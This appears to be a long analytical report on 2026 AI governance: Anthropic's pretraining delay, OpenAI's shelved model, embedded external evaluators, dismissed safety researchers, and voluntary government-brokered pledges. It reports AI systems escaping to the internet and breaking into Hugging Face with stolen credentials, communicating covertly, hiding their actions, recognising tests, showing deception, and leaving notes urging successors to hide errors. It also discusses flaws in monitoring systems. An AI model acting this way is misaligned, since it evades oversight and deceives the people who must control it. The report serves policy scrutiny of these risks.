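Outsiders gained no decision-making power. Anthropic sets the starting date, judges when its safeguards are ready, and decides which work counts as capabilities research and which as exempt safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule and that Amodei did not say who would check the 14 days.

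### How six weeks can become two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The estimate depends on the assumption that only pretraining is delayed. Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods during the six weeks, with help from the models they already have, and the January run benefits from whatever they find. The company mainly loses the extra help that the new model would have given. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the new model would make research 6% faster. Going without it for 42 days would then lose 6% of 42 days of progress, or about two and a half days.

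The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it recurs with every new model. Each model becomes available to help with research later, which delays its successor, and the delays accumulate.

| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
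| The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants a law to require | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from wide distributions, and each row has its own generous assumption. Anthropic called its wait an experiment and did not promise to keep it throughout the acceleration. For the longer wait, the forecasters assumed the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement to a model. Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day figure is slightly too low.

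The forecasters want AI research paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate, but they still gave Anthropic some credit, calling the 14-day wait "non-negligible". A larger limitation is that their figures measure only when capabilities arrive, whereas Anthropic's stated purpose was to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. If the additional staff achieve that by January, the delay will have reduced risk even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it.

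### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a useful comparison because the model was ready to sell, and OpenAI had planned to release it in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that month that the model had shown more deception than its predecessor and more trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the halt to safety concerns that OpenAI's own researchers had raised.

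OpenAI lost the income from a finished product until GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it in November. That is a more tangible loss than delaying the start of a model that does not exist yet, though perhaps not a larger one. OpenAI also tested its model against a standard and held it back when it fell short, which is close to what METR had in mind in 2023, whereas Anthropic acted without a failed test. Both companies made the decision themselves rather than leaving it to an outsider.

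Employees at OpenAI had influence by running the tests and objecting to the results, which was less dramatic than resigning or writing open letters. Outsiders cannot tell how much the public calls for a slowdown strengthened their position, but it must be easier to argue for holding back a model when the chief executive has just publicly endorsed pacing.

Rodriguez reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, even though testers had told the company they could not determine whether the model was safe, partly because it recognised about half of the tests as tests. OpenAI may have shelved Astra's successor because it had become stricter, or only because a clearly bad result is harder to overrule than an uncertain one.

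### Conviction, the share offering and the pause that campaigners wanted

Amodei's stated reasons for changing his mind are fairly well supported. After working inside Anthropic, METR reported in November that AI capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. According to Tech Trenches, which describes these findings, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had also accepted delays before it began talking about pacing. It held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said this had probably erased much of a lead of several months.

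The share filing of 26 October is harder to reconcile with the essay. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that its core plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. Amodei had given this same process as his first reason to slow down. He could reply that he wants to make the process gradual and supervised, not stop it, but the filing shows how much pressure there is to do otherwise.

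Other people saw the pacing campaign as preparation for the share offering, which raised $81 billion. Karpf (2026) complained in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was worried but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Tech Trenches noted that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and two more models ten days before the shares began trading on 19 November.

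The dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because a company that releases models every few weeks, in the year it goes public, will publish almost anything close to a launch or a financing event. If the aim was to impress investors, the filing should have emphasized Anthropic's willingness to slow down, but Mowshowitz found that the company played this down and tried to sound as normal as possible. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company listed a pretraining delay of more than a month among the risks to its business and warned that such delays could reduce revenue and leave it behind competitors.

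Tech Trenches treats that delay and the one in the November essay as the same, and the dates fit. If so, Anthropic first presented the delay as a risk and then, once it had the money, as an example to the industry. This is unflattering, but it would also mean that the company decided on the delay before the listing and disclosed it in a document where false statements carry legal penalties, which is better evidence that the delay is real than an essay would be. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought.

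Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in early September that the summer's temporary slowdowns were "a good first step" and that he next wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry. Lifland viewed the November measures in much the same way. Anthropic has made some movement in that direction. According to Tech Trenches, it offered in June to slow down only if every rival did the same, but by November it was accepting small delays on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also called for a law to impose the longer waiting period on all frontier developers. But Tech Trenches notes that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting to Congress in October was considerably weaker. It would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

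Whether pacing has become a substitute for a pause depends on what people would have won without it. Amodei still calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone, because if he would, only a practical disagreement about China remains, and if he wouldn't, he simply wants to keep building. Amodei's other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely, suggest that he wouldn't support one.

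In 2023, campaigners called for every AI laboratory to pause for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. Anthropic has delayed one stage of work on one model by at least six weeks, and only Anthropic can confirm the dates. If the delay was meant to weaken the campaigners' demand, it has not worked so far. Protesters have gathered outside Anthropic's offices, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety has declared that the company is not a safe laboratory, and some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence outright. The effect may be different on legislators who never wanted a pause, because Amodei has given them a milder option to vote for.

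## How the demand for outside evaluators became contracts

Outsiders need a company's cooperation to check whether it really delayed a model or whether its safeguards work. In March 2024, more than 100 AI experts signed an open letter asking for a modest form of that cooperation. They complained that companies' terms of service were curbing independent safety research, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). Someone who tries to coax dangerous advice out of a chatbot usually breaks the company's rules, even if they plan to report the flaw. The signatories, including Deborah Raji, who worked on the face-analysis audits, wanted "safe harbours", or promises not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts.

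### Invitations instead of rights

Nearly eight months later, AI testers still had no general protection of this kind. Researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI, held a workshop that October, and many speakers repeated the demand. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) contrasts AI testers with software security researchers, who have legal protections, established ways to report flaws and often a reward. Humane Intelligence's chief executive, Rumman Chowdhury, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

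Companies let in more testers, but by invitation. In August 2024, Anthropic offered selected researchers up to $15,000 for finding ways past new safeguards. Invited testers often see more than the public can, such as a model that is not yet on sale. But the company chooses the tester, the product and the date, and a safe harbour would have taken those choices away. The original demand was for a right that any researcher could use, so companies adopted a narrower version of it.

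Two of the invited testers were government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, from September 2025, reports that CAISI found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other software for its user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of these also led to fixes.

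The evidence of influence here is unusually strong for this subject, because OpenAI named the critics, the criticism and the change. It had little to lose by giving them credit. The repairs improved its products, took little time and were finished before it told anyone about them, and no one had asked it to hold back a model or share a decision.

OpenAI's other arrangements in 2025 were similar. OpenAI had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 they examined deception and skill at cyberattacks, among other things. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, a marketing company, testers signed confidentiality agreements, OpenAI reviewed their drafts to keep sensitive details out, and it offered them money or cheap computing power whatever they found.

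In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR wider access, letting it study their most capable internal models and sharing unpublished information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without any human knowing.

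### The Hugging Face investigation

About two months after METR published that conclusion, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two models took part, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased research system. Fortune reported that they reached the open internet through a previously unknown flaw, then used stolen credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's live systems. The agents also communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

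OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to investigate. The original plan was for two days at OpenAI, but after the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, the investigation grew to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, according to Reuters.

Three people could not read everything in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. In their report, published in late August, they acknowledged that such agents have much worse judgment than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, noted his comments, but the researchers had admitted these weaknesses themselves.

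OpenAI redacted unpublished information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing the company's comments, though they said the report had lost nothing else important to their conclusions. They praised the access they eventually received. OpenAI also influenced the report without having to threaten anyone. METR and Redwood conceded Reuters' most telling point about the arrangement, that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future accidents and that this worry affected what they wrote and cut.

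During the same summer, METR and Redwood tested a closer arrangement. Each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could read code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them and they had to use company devices that never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those affecting safeguards in use, but the researchers had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report. A broad summary was published in October, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

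Outside evaluators had usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in AI deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which occurred much earlier in development. A dangerous model may do harm inside the company long before any customer can use it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. A finished model may behave well because it recognises a test.

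Apollo's remedy was the embedded evaluator, an outside tester who works inside the company with, Apollo hoped, the same access to internal systems and staff as an employee. Apollo was preparing to offer such evaluations itself, but its argument holds regardless of that interest, because a test of the finished GPT-5.6 Sol would have revealed nothing about what an unreleased model was doing in July.

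### Two pledges and five conditions

In his 12 September 2026 essay calling for slower AI development, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators with employee-level access and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Within days, OpenAI added that the evaluators should have "editorial independence".

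Evaluators responded by trying to define what the companies had promised. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, more than 100 people set out five conditions, and the number later passed 200. They asked for the following:

1. Evaluators should be independent of the companies, without other significant business with them or payment that depends on the findings.
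2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and evidence, and speak directly to company boards. Companies could redact material for a limited time, to protect a short list of interests such as security and intellectual property.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering results, whether by suing them or by cutting off their money.
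5. Evaluators should have the access of senior employees who do comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The letter came six days after the pledges, so it cannot have caused them, and its signatories could only hope to influence the details. Amodei had given the Hugging Face incident as a reason for his change of mind, and Altman was following Amodei. METR and Redwood's investigation may have contributed by showing how serious the incident was, but the agents' behaviour would have been alarming without it.

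Many of the signatories also stood to benefit, because the Forum is a network of evaluators whose members would receive much of the new work. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and academics who would not receive this work also signed. Besides embedding, the signatories asked companies to support wider research access, which would help people outside their group.

In October, researchers at two US think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations, released a second letter, "Trust Needs Evidence". Its 141 signatories included company and government staff, and it called for shared standards so that results would be comparable between countries. In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, Pielemeier (2026) compared it with the Forum's letter and two others and found little overlap among their signatories, which he regarded as evidence of poor coordination. A company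 that faces several lists of requests can also pick the easiest items from each.

### Anthropic's first evaluator and the problem of money

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on the same day as the Forum's letter. It chose Faculty, an AI company that is part of the consulting group Accenture, to test its models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that embedded evaluators could watch models develop during training, speak directly to employees and verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic had not yet decided what the evaluators could see or how they would report.

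Accenture's independence was an obvious problem. In December 2025 it had announced a commercial partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to Accenture's business clients, and it planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. That looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the Forum's first condition would rule out. According to Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos*, some critics also doubted Accenture's competence and mocked the idea that a consulting firm could do this job.

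Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly. It told AFP that the work was too urgent to wait for a better system, and that governments or a pooled fund should eventually provide the money (*Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the field. That is enough to attract firms that would not have entered a business run mostly by small nonprofits. It could also make those firms dependent on the companies they evaluate, as auditors can come to depend on the clients who pay them.

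METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, so Anthropic discussed a different arrangement in which METR would use its own funds. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics still questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that the Accenture deal is non-exclusive and that Anthropic would keep training and releasing models while evaluators worked. Anthropic promised to name others "in the coming weeks", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. METR published its November report on Anthropic. Though heavily redacted, the report alarmed people about how close the leading companies were to having AI build its own successors.

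### Bargaining over who could publish what

Despite the pledges of editorial freedom, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time.

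Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to approve reports while the two sides built a working relationship. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator, its first embedded team will need Anthropic's approval to publish, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's words "without editorial control". OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve whole reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

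One of Reuters' sources thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Nobody has explained why. The Forum's letter may have made the evaluators more determined, but they had their own reasons to resist, since a report that a company can rewrite is of little use. Their bargaining position was weak because the companies could choose other evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the same imbalance and attributes it to the lack of common rules.

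The ban on evaluators working at two companies would have made the imbalance worse. It would protect secrets, but if it applied to whole organisations, an evaluator that lost its one client would lose all its access. It would also stop a team from comparing two companies' practices, which is one of the more useful things an outsider can do.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. On 8 October they published a letter urging the company to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems.

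OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why they were fired. OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details, according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote that a manager had told him, without putting anything in writing, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for warning for months that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing intellectual property.

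Both accounts could be partly true. Staff who help an investigation have to decide quickly what an outsider needs to know, and a security team might later call some of those decisions violations. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have dismissed three employees who had caused it less trouble for the same thing. The messages might settle this, but neither side has published them. Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to drop METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month.

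Whatever the cause, the dismissals could make embedded evaluation less effective. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). An evaluator with excellent technical access still depends on employees to explain which records matter. The Forum's five conditions include protecting evaluators from retaliation but not protecting the employees who talk to them, an omission that looked more serious in October than in September.

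### What OpenAI signed in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued the company that week, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control". The lawsuit probably did not cause the agreements, because OpenAI had said five weeks earlier that it was completing the contracts. OpenAI connected the agreements to the White House accord, which its leaders had signed in September. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

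Apollo's contract is the most detailed. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any such attempt. The researchers can see relevant code, training data and records, and query intermediate versions of models. They will publish two reports.

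METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. The two had also agreed in outline on a second study, which would examine OpenAI's monitoring, but had not agreed on its scope. Transluce has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough.

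Goodfire, which develops tools for seeing how models work internally, will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined, which could count for or against Goodfire's independence.

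| Condition | What evaluators asked for | What the companies had promised by late September | What OpenAI's November contracts grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, serious incidents, and how the company trains, uses and oversees them | Anthropic: how the company operates and whether it keeps its commitments | Apollo: four claims about subversion. METR: one training run. Transluce: alignment tests. Goodfire: monitoring and debugging of training |
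| Access | The same as senior staff doing comparable work | OpenAI: "employee-like". Anthropic: "comparable to an employee's" | Apollo and Transluce: selected models and records. METR: versions of the model and records from one run. Goodfire: "deep access". No internal Slack for any of them |
| Choice of staff | Candid one-to-one talks with relevant employees | Anthropic: direct conversations with employees | Apollo: employees OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names. Transluce: researchers OpenAI approves. METR and Goodfire: none reported |
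| Length | Apollo: persistent access | OpenAI: continued access, by Balesni's account | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027. METR and Goodfire: no figure reported |
| Redaction | Only for a limited time, and only for a few protected interests | OpenAI: companies may protect sensitive information | Apollo: OpenAI can redact evidence, though not because it is unflattering, and Apollo can explain the effect. Others: no detailed terms reported |
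| Publication | Full editorial control, with findings and evidence made public | Anthropic: "without editorial control". OpenAI: "editorial independence" | Apollo: two reports. Transluce: nothing about internal-only models. Goodfire: selected findings. METR: no detailed terms reported |
| Funding | No payment tied to results, and money that survives bad news | Anthropic: pooled or government funds in the long term | Apollo and Transluce: computing power from OpenAI. METR: takes no money from AI companies. Goodfire: none reported |
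| Protection from retaliation | Safeguards against lawsuits and loss of funding | None reported | None reported for any of the four |

Apollo's contract shows more of the evaluator's influence than the other contracts do. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities*, published on 1 October 2026, lists four claims a developer should be able to make before continuing to build frontier AI. OpenAI's four claims are the same, in nearly the same words. Apollo may have drafted them with OpenAI in mind, or even with its help, since the two had worked together on AI deception in 2025. Still, Apollo had decided what it wanted to examine, and OpenAI agreed to it. OpenAI also had reason to care about the subject, because it had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, left notes advising its successors to hide errors.

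### Whether the contracts are a retreat

Critics said the contracts fell short of Altman's promise. An ordinary employee can talk to colleagues and read internal discussions, but Apollo's team can talk only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots", but that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to them at all.

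Apollo also cannot publish what an employee says in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that managers shortened a safety test to meet a deadline. If the records don't show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined a request and that this limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said. Reporting the refusal is better than silence, because an unexplained refusal will make readers suspicious. But the restriction gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish the kind of information that companies don't write down.

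All three dismissed researchers, who know the company well but are in a dispute with it, called the contracts a retreat. Balesni recalled that in his last week he watched evaluators bargain for small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had the final say over much of what the evaluators would examine, approved the members of many teams, and offered each organisation different terms.

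OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expected "to deepen these relationships over time". It said evaluators could ask to speak to employees who were not on the list, and that the process for confirming what evaluators learned informally was meant to help them use that information. Apollo called its own contract an ambitious first step. A contractor would probably say this anyway, but Apollo had published demanding principles only weeks before, and signing a bad deal could have done some damage to its reputation.

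The security argument is strong. A checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training) would be very valuable to a competitor or a foreign government, as would knowledge of how OpenAI trains its models. Small nonprofits lack a large company's defences. Some of the same evaluators also work with OpenAI's rivals, and even an honest researcher cannot forget what she learned at one company when she works with another. OpenAI also had little experience to go on. The Frontier Model Forum has pointed out that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, so a company cannot easily replace a careless evaluator.

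The same argument explains some of the limits much better than others. Company-owned laptops, supervised visits and redactions of technical detail all protect secrets, and "Minimum Conditions" allows redaction for security and intellectual property. A list of approved employees protects secrets less well, since anyone on it can reveal them, and it also lets management decide which opinions an evaluator hears. Leaving broader questions out of scope does little for security. Mowshowitz pointed out that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considered an embedded evaluator's main job. Checking this would require board minutes and testing records, which an evaluator could read in a locked room to keep them secure.

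Still, the contracts give outsiders more than they had before. The three Hugging Face investigators had six days, while Apollo's six researchers will have around 500 working days between them if they work full time. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions to their public summary in October, whereas Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) notes that outsiders could still find it hard to check those conclusions without the evidence. OpenAI also signed the contracts when no law required it to, a point Mowshowitz put first even though he thought the company had broken its promise.

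The agreements improve on past practice but fall short of the pledge, most of all where security concerns least explain the gap. OpenAI granted narrower access than critics demanded and put off outside scrutiny of its decisions. The agreements still take up its staff time and computing power and create some risk of leaks. None of the four evaluators can delay a release, though "Minimum Conditions" did not call for that power.

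Even with better access, evaluation will remain scientifically difficult. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to generalize test results beyond the settings in which researchers test a model. An embedded evaluator can observe more of those settings but not all of them, and may reach a well-founded conclusion about one training run when the public wants to know whether the company is safe.

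Apollo's reports will give the first good indication of whether OpenAI means this as a beginning. If they list many refused confirmations and heavily redacted evidence, it will be hard to believe OpenAI's promise not to withhold information just because it is unflattering. The scope of METR's second study will be another indication. Transluce's follow-up in early 2027 may matter most, because OpenAI has agreed in principle to show Transluce how test results affect the decision to release a model.

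## Pledges brokered by governments and how well they were kept

OpenAI linked its evaluator contracts to an accord it had signed at the White House seven weeks earlier. In a brokered pledge like this, a government gets rival companies to make the same promises on the same day, but the promises are not legally binding. Four such pledges cover the most advanced AI systems: the White House commitments of July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul in May 2024, the White House accord of 29 September 2026 (formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities), and the Paris Call of 9 November 2026.

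### How governments get companies to sign

Governments usually broker pledges when the public is alarmed about something they cannot or will not address by law. In 2023 new chatbots were causing fascination and concern, as O'Brien and Miller reported for AP, and Congress had passed no law on them. President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May. Biden met outside researchers in June, and Harris met labour, consumer and civil rights groups in July, shortly before seven companies announced their commitments. Only the companies had to agree to the wording, though officials had heard from critics. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), officials also held a meeting on cybersecurity because the companies asked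 for one.

By September 2026 there were more reasons for alarm. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists the break-in at Hugging Face, similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, Jacob Coxon's warning, and calls from Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk to slow down. President Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed new legislation, and Johnson wanted voluntary commitments instead. They met more than a dozen technology leaders on 29 September. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, names Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and representatives of Microsoft and Palantir among the guests, none of whom signed. The article mentions no campaigners or independent researchers. Representative Yvette Clarke, a Democrat, complained of "another closed-door meeting".

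The accord fits Lyon's theory that officials turn to pledges when political opposition has blocked stronger measures. It fits less well with the theory that companies volunteer to prevent a law, since the president opposed one. But some members of Congress had introduced bills and the midterm elections were five weeks away, so the executives may have been thinking about the next Congress.

The Paris meeting was much more open. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), President Macron gathered about fifty people, in person or by video, including heads of government, the US Treasury Secretary, United Nations officials, executives of seven companies, Yoshua Bengio and civil society representatives. Four organisations from outside government and business signed the text in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety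 and security* (2026): Bengio's LawZero, the French think tank Ifri, AI Safety Connect and SaferAI.

SaferAI signed the Paris Call even though its researchers had given no company's safety framework more than 34%. Signing may have gained it a say in the shared standards that the declaration promises, but it also lent SaferAI's name to a text far less demanding than its own criteria. This could be the start of what Selznick called formal co-optation, or it could be ordinary cooperation, and only SaferAI's later conduct could show which. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that another French group, CeSIA, complained that the declaration lacked teeth.

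A government that brokers a pledge may also have an interest in the companies that sign it. Shortly before Canada signed an AI safety declaration, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a $1.6 billion public investment in Cohere, another signatory, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*.

It is unclear exactly who signed in Paris. The Canadian list has six states and ten companies. The list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the civil society groups and one company, Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

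### The four texts compared

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 | Paris, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 | 9 or 10 |
| Firmest promise | "Commit to" internal and external attack tests | Not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the company's thresholds | "Implement" controls, with an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | "Commit to implement" ways to shut models down |
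| Softest promise | "Work toward" sharing information | Explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part | Meet regularly to update standards | "Recognize the importance" of continuous risk management |
| Deadline | None | A published framework by the next summit, in February 2025 | None | None |
| Secrecy | Only one of eight commitments requires public reporting | Exception for sensitive commercial information, if disclosure would do disproportionate harm | No duty to publish | Duty to publish only "non-sensitive" findings |
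| Outside checks | Testers look for flaws in models | Left to each company to explain | An auditor assesses whether controls work "as intended" | Evaluators test models "where appropriate" |
| Penalties | None | None | None | None |

The 2023 commitments had a narrow scope. The model-specific promises in the July version, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. A developer whose next model was slightly weaker than GPT-4 therefore had no obligations for it under those promises. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, considered the focus on frontier models notable, and it does direct effort to where new dangers are most likely to appear. But it would have required almost nothing of the eight companies that joined in September, most of which were well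 behind the frontier. For them, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead set the threshold at the most advanced model each company had made itself.

The weak point of the 2026 accord is the auditor's job. An auditor is to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. The auditor does not have to judge whether the intention was good enough. If a company intends its monitor to catch only agents that reach the open internet, and the monitor catches every one that does, the control passes even if agents are damaging the company's own network. The auditor then reports to a committee of the company's board. Companies did not promise to publish anything, so they needed no exception for commercial secrets.

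The Paris Call makes many promises but qualifies them heavily. Developers agreed to support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company can keep that promise without changing what it does. Signatories also commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" under the oversight of national authorities and with independent evaluation. This is the strongest language in any of the four pledges, but it depends on authorities having set or recognised such standards, and a company that wanted to refuse an evaluator would cite the weaker passage.

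The promise to be able to shut models down is firmer. It covers training and internal use, which is where OpenAI's agents were running when they broke into Hugging Face. It applies only to models within the developer's control, which is reasonable because nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it.

### What three governments asked for without the companies

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched another text. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) presents it as a response to AI systems getting around safeguards. More than 20 world leaders signed it, but no companies did. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that the leaders wanted mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks.

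Canada, Finland and Norway signed both this call and, seven weeks later, the Paris Call, which companies also signed. In the first call, leaders had sought mandatory testing, while the Paris signatories supported evaluation where appropriate. The leaders had also urged UN members to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. The Paris signatories agreed to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help.

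This is a better comparison than most in this field, because three of the governments were the same and little time had passed. It suggests that the text was weaker because the companies had to sign it. But the companies may not have asked for every change. France hosted the talks and wants a strong AI industry of its own, and leaders can call for something more easily than they can agree to do it. Even the September call did not include a request for a slowdown.

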